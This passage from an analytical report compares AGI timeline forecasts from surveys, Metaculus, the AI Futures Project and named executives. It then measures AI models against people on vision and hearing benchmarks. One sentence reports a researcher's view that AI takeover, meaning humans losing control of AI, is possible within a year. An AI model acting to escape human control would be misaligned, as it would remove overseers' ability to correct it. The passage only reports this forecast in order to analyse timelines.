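The panel also answered a narrower question, about how long a software task AI models will be able to complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly below both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. For a time horizon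 of eight hours, the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

Even if the panel proves too cautious about time horizons, it would be rash to bring its 2050 date for AGI forward in proportion. The time horizon covers software tasks, most of which a text-only system can do, but AGI by the panel's definition must also outperform 90% of film editors.

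### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

On 26 July 2026, the list of AGI questions on Metaculus showed August 2028 for the first weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, the question with the model car. About 1,800 people had submitted forecasts on the first question and about 1,900 on the second. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts on both questions, including the one with a robotics test, had gone from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

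The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research by 2027. The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By January 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in 2034. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that the group had promised to revise its dates in both directions. In August 2026 the group reported slightly shorter timelines.

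The largest revision came in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new figures in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was a METR report on how much AI has sped up research inside Anthropic.

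These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That assumption is especially important here because the forecasters are also calling for an industry-wide pause. If a pause happened, the event would come later than 2027, but that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

### What named people have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his earlier forecasts, which were five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026. In ten months the early end of his range moved from 2030 to 2028, and the late end moved further, from 2035 to 2029. He still lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, none of which is a sense.

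Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use text, audio, video, a mouse and a keyboard. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praises the company for making a prediction at all, tries to make the prediction precise enough to test, and concludes that it probably won't come true.

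Mowshowitz's forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's but a little slower. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about losing control, which could happen before or after AI matches human ability.

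People who expect slower progress tend to dispute the reasoning without giving a date. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises several of their arguments. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is not imminent. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think one is unlikely. These views are not forecasts of late AGI, because AI could reach human level through steady progress without an intelligence explosion. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year, as HotNews.ro reported. He expected real-world inertia to delay complete social change, which is a different event from AI reaching a given capability.

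In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on AI papers when they expected AGI, and they disagreed about whether it already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought it already exists or will within five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

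### The forecasts side by side

The last column gives the least that a system would need in order to meet each definition.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | System needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Text-only, or nearly |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Text-only, or nearly |
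| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 (superforecasters 2028) | Text-only |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Audiovisual |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Audiovisual |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 | Audiovisual (sight only) |
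| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | Audiovisual |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Audiovisual |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Not specified |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AGI (intellectual tasks) | 47% say now or within two years, 66% now or within five | Not specified |
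| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | Median October 2032 | Embodied |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | Median 2042 | Embodied, with smell and taste |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | Median 2098 | Embodied, with smell and taste |

### Disagreements that remain

Who answers appears to matter at least as much as which senses the machine needs. The forecasts for embodied systems don't come last, as they would if definitions explained most of the spread. The Metaculus question that requires a robot has a median of 2032, while the expert panel's AGI, which needs no body, has a conditional median of 2050. HLMI covers every physical task and has to be cheaper than human labour, yet AI researchers in 2024 expected it before the panel expects AI to master desk work. The definitions also differ in smaller ways. For instance, HLMI may consist of many specialised machines,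 and nobody has to agree that it exists. But these differences seem too minor to reverse the order.

An older survey also suggests that people don't base their dates on a view about what bodies and senses add, though its sample was small. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They first asked which lines of research would contribute most. About 35% chose embodied systems and 4% chose robotics. Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether people who thought embodiment important would give later dates, but they found no such link.

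Forecasts with matching definitions disagree most about white-collar work. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all of it before 2028. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 for a standard that is, if anything, easier, because AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional and may fail at a tenth of the tasks. Some of the gap could exist because the METR report came out after the panel had answered, and some comes from the assumption of no slowdown and from the panel having to agree. But the two events are so similar that most of a gap this large still reflects different beliefs.

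Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Answers also varied widely in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where everyone had the same definition. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the average was 2081 because a few people chose remote years from a menu that ran to 5000. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% mark, and 28 did for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the figures, which makes the dates look earlier than the whole group's answers would suggest.

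People's views on whether current methods are enough for AGI do not determine when they expect it. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that existing methods will do, and 26.2% said that they might. Since 66% said that AGI is already here or will arrive within five years, at least 18% of respondents must believe this and also think that it needs a breakthrough, which they presumably expect soon.

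### Who answers

The choice of respondents can move a median by a decade. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups, and the results show how:

| Group | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |

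People who attend a conference on AGI have usually decided that it is worth working on. They were also the most likely to reply, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised both events. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040, the same as for all four groups together.

The 10% response rate in AI Impacts' newest round raises the same worry. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI before 2042, but researchers who expect it that early were twice as likely to reply as the rest. Then only a third of the people invited would expect it before 2042, and the true median would be later. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could look up for everyone on the mailing list, but it can't rule out a link between replying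 and opinions about AI, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find participants. The AI Futures Project regards people who build AI as more bullish than others. If so, a sample with more of them would have given an earlier date than 2042. It is impossible to tell from the survey whether the two biases cancel out or one is much larger.

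Being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting, which is a reason to survey superforecasters too. Their median of 2047 is three years earlier than the experts' 2050. This weakens the suspicion that experts say what suits their profession, although both groups could have read the same articles and made the same mistake. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is close probably have more reason to answer a question about when it will arrive.

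### Who gains

A handful of people, many of whom run AI companies, get most of the attention in public debate. The organisers of another survey of AI researchers complained that a wide range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). An executive who says that AGI is two years away may find it easier to raise money and hire staff. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

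One reply is that executives see models and research results months before anyone else, so ignoring their forecasts would discard information. Another is that people without company shares to promote also give early dates. One is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who left OpenAI and now argues for slowing the industry down. He has a cause too, and an early date helps a campaign for a pause as much as a sales pitch. Metaculus forecasters have less at stake, and their dates are also early.

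Sarma and colleagues treat companies' investment as evidence, since investors lose money if they are wrong. But a data centre can pay for itself even if AI becomes a very useful office tool and never reaches human level, which weakens the argument. A dated prediction is a better test of sincerity because anyone can check it. Anthropic's prediction is for early 2027, the earliest date in the table.

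## Sight: how models process images and how they compare with people

Most definitions of human level that go beyond writing software require sight, so dates such as 2027 or 2028 are plausible only if models soon process images about as well as people do. On recent tests that both have taken, people still outperform the best models by about 4 to nearly 40 points, depending on the test and the tools the model can use.

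### From pixels to vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for its red, green and blue light. A typical multimodal model converts this grid into the same kind of data that it uses for text:

1. Software resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts, for example 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, 14 fit across and 14 fit down, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
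3. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model turns them into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, by calculating z = Ex + p. Here x is the patch's 768 numbers, E is a table of weights learned in training, and p marks where in the image the patch came from.
4. A neural network called a vision encoder updates each vector using the others. The vector for a patch of brown fur can then reflect the fact that the fur belongs to a dog's ear.
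5. A final layer converts the vectors to the length that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time.

Some models accept images much larger than 224 pixels square, and some merge neighbouring patches to save computing, since the number of patches grows with the area of the image. An image 2,048 pixels square has 16,384 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 84 times as many as an image 224 pixels square.

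Models can lose fine detail at several points. Shrinking an image from 2,048 pixels wide to 224 reduces a four-pixel-wide line to less than half a pixel, so it fades into its background. Cutting the image into patches splits a long line among many of them, and the model then has to identify which pieces join up.

The vectors need not lose any information. The language part of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, more than enough to store all 768 numbers from a patch. But training preserves only the information that helps the model do well on its training data, and the exact curve of an edge rarely helps to name a dog.

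Video loses more information, because software usually passes only some of the frames to the model. The default for Qwen3.8-27B is two per second, so an event that lasts less than half a second can fall entirely between frames. At that rate, an hour of video produces 7,200 frames. At 196 vectors each, they would come to 1.4 million, more than five times the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens. For hour-long videos, Qwen recommends allowing about 224,000 tokens, or roughly 31 per frame at the default rate. Developers therefore have to trade the sharpness of each frame against the number of frames.

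### Why ImageNet did not settle the matter

Machines first seemed to overtake people at sight around 2015, on the ImageNet benchmark. A program had to label photographs using 1,000 categories, and its answer counted as wrong if none of its five best guesses was correct. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised the task and got 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 images wrong. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94%, and by the end of the year they had reduced it to 3.57%.

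The human baseline was essentially one person, Karpathy. Many of the categories were dog breeds, so some of his errors reflected his knowledge of dogs rather than his eyesight. Above all, naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of sight. A program could do it perfectly and still be unable to tell which of two cups is nearer or where a tangled cable leads.

### Puzzles for young children

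Newer tests focus on skills like these. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. In one question, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test-taker has to match each item to its bin. Others involve mazes, folded paper or stacks of blocks. Chen and colleagues removed images that relied on written text or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on its answer.

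Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The table shows how widely the best model's results varied by question type. Each type has about 18 questions on average, so the score in each row is a rough estimate.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
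|---|---|---|
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% |
| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% |
| Metro maps | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Unfolding a cube | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% |
| Finding the same figure | 80.0% | 14.7% |
| Connecting items along lines | 89.5% | 13.2% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each age group had 20 children, who were given one 45-minute class period to finish. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school population, so the comparison with particular ages is approximate.

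Models improved quickly after that. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a table with scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). In August, Qwen reported 85.6% for Qwen3.8-27B. These scores come from developers' own tables, and independent researchers may not have repeated the tests.

A more serious problem with comparing these scores with the adults' 94.1% is that the models could write and run code while answering, which the adults could not. Some uses of code seem fair, such as cropping and enlarging part of a picture, which is much like a person leaning in for a closer look. But a program can also solve a maze with a standard path-finding method, which removes most of the visual difficulty. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and machines should have the same tools would exclude this use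 of code.

Without code, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision, 28 points below the adults. That was the highest score without code in either developer's table, but Kimi's table gives BabyVision scores only with Python code, so the leading models may do better without code than this score suggests.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using 500 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%, and the best of 20 models, GPT-5, scored 67.3%. GPT-5 came closest to the children on visual memory, at 82%, and was furthest behind on tracking, at 48%. Only three children took the test, far too few to represent children that age. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the newest models.

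### Working out what a picture implies

Most of the questions in BabyVision and KidVis concern shapes and lines that are fully visible, but people also infer much that a picture doesn't show directly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. The researchers did the work for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and its partner Elorian. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars. Another is why someone in a video stops running after a bus. A third is what number is on a hidden label in a row of laboratory beakers, which can be inferred from the labels on either side.

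The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 522 tasks, 288 with still images and 234 with silent video clips. Models answer in their own words, and the language model Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against criteria that people wrote. An answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. When Guo and colleagues had models from two other companies repeat the marking, the verdicts matched on more than 95% of the answers.

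Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale AI's leaderboard page, Scale Labs, has since ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. Both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points, so neither model is clearly ahead.

Models did worst on social questions, averaging 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on the other three groups. Human participants scored 89.1% on the social questions. Answers to these questions depend on the viewer's culture as well as on sight, and Guo and colleagues treat the results on beliefs and feelings as measures of agreement with the annotators, not as facts about the people in the pictures.

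Four models appear both in Kimi's BabyVision table and in the results from Guo and colleagues:

| | BabyVision, with code | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| People, without tools | 94.1% | 93.1% |

Tools account for only part of the difference. Guo and colleagues ran models on 388 of the tasks through Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model run code and inspect an image repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. So a model can come close to adults on children's puzzles and still be far behind them at understanding ordinary scenes.

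### Scientific images

Specialist work requires different visual skills. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images and tools for running code and inspecting pictures. Each model attempted every question three times and received credit only if all three answers were correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

One question includes an image of a gel, a sheet on which laboratory workers separate proteins by size. The task is to estimate the approximate weight of the protein in spot 22. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed the image or parts of it 20 times and drew grids and reference lines on it, but got the answer wrong. It apparently measured the position of the printed label "22" and its pointer instead of the faint spot beside them.

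Without biologists' scores on the same questions, the 64% score cannot show how close models are to people. The results are more useful for judging reliability. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but Kimi K3.1 Pro got only 45% right all three times. A laboratory could not rely on a model whose reading of the same gel changes from one attempt to the next.

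### Why models fall behind

Some researchers attribute visual errors to the way models encode images. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting pictures into patches breaks up continuous lines, which would explain why tracking was GPT-5's weakest skill. The effect of tools fits this explanation, since enlarging part of an image spreads each object over more patches. For video, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with up to 500 frames than with 10, so missing frames cause some errors.

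But encoding can't explain most of the gap on children's puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision without code, while Qwen3.6-27B, a predecessor of the same size, scored 28.9%. Qwen says the newer model is built on the architecture of its earlier 3.5 series and does not attribute the gain to a new way of encoding images. Any firm limit that patches put on performance must be well above what earlier models achieved.

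Encoding explains even less about *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, because the reviewers rejected any question that became obvious once they enlarged the relevant part of the picture. Tools reduced total errors across the four pairs of models and programs from 944 to 759, but errors in which a model mistook overlap in a flat picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues conclude that zooming cannot recover lost depth. However, people saw the same flat pictures and scored 94.9% on physical and spatial questions, so the pictures must contain enough information about depth, which the models do not use well.

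Another explanation is that models rely too much on language. Wang and colleagues describe models that were shown a five-legged cat and reported the usual four legs. Chen and colleagues think models turn shapes into verbal descriptions too vague for the task. In one puzzle, where a person would compare the outlines of the candidate pieces, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described them in terms of a "shoulder" and a "narrow neck" and chose the wrong one.

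The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* when Guo and colleagues removed the images, so it was not just guessing from the wording of the questions. Even when a model uses an image, its expectations could override some of what is there, as with the cat. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of 280 puzzles in which image generators drew the answer instead of describing it. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped, but the best generator scored 18.3% and none solved any of the mazes. The comparison is weak because different models answered in words. The largest Qwen3-VL model also did slightly better on BabyVision with written reasoning (22.2%) than without it (19.5%).

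Training data is a more convincing explanation for the puzzles. Captions on the web usually name what a picture contains. They seldom record which line leads to which bin or whether a car would fit into a space, so a model trained on them has little reason to learn such things. Better training could also explain how Qwen more than doubled its score without making the model larger. The drawback is that BabyVision has been public since January, and developers can easily make similar puzzles for practice. A model might then improve at mazes without getting much better at seeing. (*BabyVLM-V2* takes another approach and trains models on recordings centred on infants' experiences.)

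Size alone seems a less reliable remedy. Among Qwen3-VL models, Wang and colleagues measured 38.6% for one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and 36.3% for one with 30 billion. On BabyVision, the largest Qwen3-VL models usually did better, though the one with 4 billion outscored the one with 8 billion.

To some extent, the tests exaggerate the gap by concentrating on what models do badly. BabyVision leaves out reading and cultural knowledge, which are strengths of current models, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. A broader test of sight would give more mixed results, with models ahead of most people at identifying plants or reading foreign signs. However, MMMU overstates visual ability. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored 42.9% on it without any images.

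The selection process in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by contrast, favours people. The reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 draft tasks and dropped those on which they could not agree. People are bound to score high on questions chosen for human agreement, so their score of 93.1% does not measure how often they interpret ordinary scenes correctly. But none of the selection steps that Guo and colleagues describe required a model to fail. The gap is almost 40 points, so selection is very unlikely to explain all of it.

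Guo and colleagues' analysis of 8,573 wrong answers also suggests no single fix will be enough. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging size or the direction someone faces, and 41% to failures to infer something the picture did not show. Only 5% came from faulty logic after the model had the facts right. The first two categories overlap, since a model that misses a visible clue will also fail to infer what it implies.

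### What the rate of improvement implies

On BabyVision without code, the best reported score rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 65.7% in August, or 16 points in seven months. At that pace, models would reach the adults' score around September 2027. This estimate is based on only two scores, which came from different testers, and practice on similar puzzles may have produced much of the gain.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* gives better evidence of general improvement because it tests models that developers built before its questions came out. The table compares successive versions of models, though in two pairs (Claude Opus and Muse Spark) the versions had different settings for how long they reason.

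| Earlier version | Later version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, 31.2% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 46.6% | +15.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, 30.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 44.6% | +14.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 24.5% | Muse Spark 1.3, 37.4% | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 39.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 41.6% | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 21.6% | GPT-6 Luna, 21.0% | −0.6 |

Three more gains of about 14 points would take the best model past the human score. Developers now release new versions every few months, so this could happen during 2027. If each version gained only as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, reaching that point would take about twenty more versions. Progress may also slow once models can answer the easier questions, particularly if depth errors remain as hard to fix as they were with tools.

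These figures make it unlikely that sight alone will delay AGI until the expert panel's median of 2050. They are harder to reconcile with forecasts that AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would require models to close most of the gap in about a year and become reliable enough for film editors, designers and laboratory scientists to depend on them. That is possible, but the current scores don't make it safe to assume.

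Matching people on these tests would not show that machines see as well as people do. Models beat the human error rate on ImageNet more than a decade ago, but researchers then found simple visual tasks that newer models could not do. The same could happen after models master *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. That test's short clips also leave out much of everyday sight, such as keeping track of a room while walking through it. Good average scores do not rule out rare, serious errors, which matter when driving a car or reading an X-ray.

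People and models also differ in speed. People can categorise a natural scene in about 150 milliseconds, according to research that Guo and colleagues cite. The models in their test averaged around 4,000 tokens of reasoning per task. At 100 tokens a second, a model would need about 40 seconds to decide whether a car fits into a gap, which is fast enough for sorting photographs but too slow for driving in traffic.

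## Hearing: speech, sounds and music

Machines' hearing is more uneven than their sight. The best audio models transcribe clearly read English with fewer errors than human transcribers usually make, but several audio models can't reliably tell whether a voice is getting louder or quieter.

### From sound waves to tokens

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, producing a list of numbers called a waveform. Many models first convert the waveform into a more compact form. *MiDashengLM-Spatial* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi about an audio model of the same name, describes one way to do this. The recording has 16,000 measurements a second. Software takes a window of 512 measurements, or 32 milliseconds, and calculates how much energy the sound has at each frequency. It groups these energies into 64 bands, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds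 and repeats. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. One second of sound becomes 100 columns of 64 numbers. An encoder then turns the grid into vectors for the language model, much as a vision encoder does with an image.

Other models use audio tokens. A neural network compresses each short stretch of sound into a vector, then replaces that vector with a token, which is the index of the closest match in a list learned during training. A language model can predict the next audio token as it predicts the next word, which also lets it produce speech. The drawback is that slightly different sounds can get the same token, which erases the difference between them.

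### What a transcript leaves out

The coffee-making robot arm had a simpler design, in which software transcribed speech and passed only the text to the language model. A transcript like this omits which words were stressed, where the speaker is standing, and background sounds such as a boiling kettle. Stress can change what a sentence means. If a householder says "I asked for the blue mug" with the stress on "blue", the robot has brought the wrong mug, but if the stress is on "I", it has probably given the mug to the wrong person.

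A model that processes the sound itself at least receives information about stress and tone of voice, though it may not use it. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) cites research in which audio models struggled to identify the stressed word in a sentence. When the tone of voice contradicted the words, models tended to rely on the words.

In *STAR-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when sounds are described in words. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe recordings in detail and then answer questions using only the descriptions. Its performance fell by 5.9% and 9.0% on two earlier audio benchmarks, so most of those questions concerned things that are easy to put into words. On STAR-Bench, it fell by 31.5% for questions about the order of events and by 35.2% for questions about space. People can judge how full a container is from the changing sound of water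 pouring into it, without being able to describe what they hear, and a robot pouring coffee could use the same cue.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "the coffee is in the top left cabinet" and the software writes "a coffee is in the top cabinet now". It replaced "the" with "a", left out "left" and added "now". That makes three errors in eight words, a rate of 37.5%.

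The formula counts all errors equally, although dropping "left" could send the robot to the wrong cabinet and writing "a" for "the" does no harm. Added words can also push the rate above 100%, as they did for one model on Thai in *MiDashengLM-Spatial*'s comparison.

### The dispute over telephone calls

In 2015 researchers claimed that the Deep Speech 2 system was competitive with human transcribers on English read aloud. Conversation is harder to transcribe, because people mumble, interrupt themselves and leave sentences unfinished. The standard test used two sets of telephone calls: Switchboard, between strangers, and CallHome, between friends and relatives.

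*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), a Microsoft paper, reported that professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11%. Its lead was one word in a thousand on the first set and three in a thousand on the second, so the claim of parity depended on measuring the human error rate accurately.

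That figure came from transcribers during their everyday work, with a second listener correcting the first. They heard the same short fragments as the software, from one side of the call, which gave them little context. The Microsoft paper also cites earlier work on a different set of calls, where transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked extremely carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. The human error rate therefore depends heavily on how carefully people work.

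IBM researchers then organised their own human transcription. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that parity was attainable but not yet achieved on Switchboard, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". IBM's transcribers must therefore have made fewer errors than Microsoft's. The paper points out that nearly all the training data resembled Switchboard, so software lost more accuracy than expert transcribers did when switching to CallHome's calls between relatives.

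*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) explains that a conversation has no objective transcript apart from what human listeners write down, and those listeners lack the speakers' shared background. So even with better transcribers, a very low error rate partly measures disagreement between them.

Machines mostly transcribe read speech, where the correct text exists in advance, at least as well as people do. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* gives 5.8% as the low end of human error rates. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the best model in Xiaomi's comparison had an error rate of 1.5% on the clearer recordings and 2.8% on the others. Chinese results were similar, with the best models getting less than 3% of characters wrong, but the best word error rates were about 16% for Vietnamese and 20% for Indonesian. The models were all fairly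 small, so leading commercial systems may do better. Accents make a fair comparison harder still, because unfamiliar pronunciation can confuse human transcribers too.

### Benchmarks beyond transcription

Four recent benchmarks test more than the words and include a measured human baseline:

- Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025), in *MMAU-Pro*, had experts write 5,305 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music, with recordings of up to ten minutes.
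- Liu and colleagues wrote 2,353 questions about basic properties of sound, the order of events and the position of sounds.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested 26 models on 32 abilities, and gave 640 of the questions to 24 adults with normal hearing, who could play each clip only once.
- Ryu and Yanaka altered one property of a speech clip, such as pitch or volume, and asked whether it increased or decreased.

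| Skill | Benchmark by | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions on speech, sounds and music | Kumar and colleagues | 77.9% | 70.4% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |
| Hearing a property rise or fall | Ryu and Yanaka | 94.4% | 51.8% (Kimi-Audio) |
| Putting three shuffled clips in order | Liu and colleagues | 88.0% | 58.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Locating sounds | Kumar and colleagues | 88.2% | 55.4% (MiDashengLM-Spatial) |
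| Locating and tracking sounds | Liu and colleagues | 73.7% | 70.3% (MiDashengLM-Spatial) |
| Understanding distorted recordings | Jin and colleagues | 70.3% | 90.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Telling overlapping speech sounds apart | Jin and colleagues | 54.2% | 38.9% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| Rhythm | Jin and colleagues | 75.7% | 66.7% (three models) |
| Musical discrimination | Jin and colleagues | 59.2% | 70.6% (several models) |
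| Absolute pitch | Jin and colleagues | 45.2% | 70.0% (DIFFA-2) |

The last five rows overstate the machines' ability, because each rests on at most 20 questions, and the best of 26 models on so short a test will partly have been lucky. Across all seven of Liu and colleagues' hearing tasks, the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly matched people, averaging 61.0% to their 64.0%. The choice of questions, however, favoured people, because Liu and colleagues kept questions about order and location only if at least two-thirds of their experts had solved them.

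The gap between people and models is widest on the simplest task, judging properties of a sound such as its volume. Guessing would score 50% on Ryu and Yanaka's questions, and none of the five models did much better. The six human listeners were right every time about volume and background noise. Replacing speech with plain tones, so that no words could distract the models, raised the best score on any property only to 64.2%.

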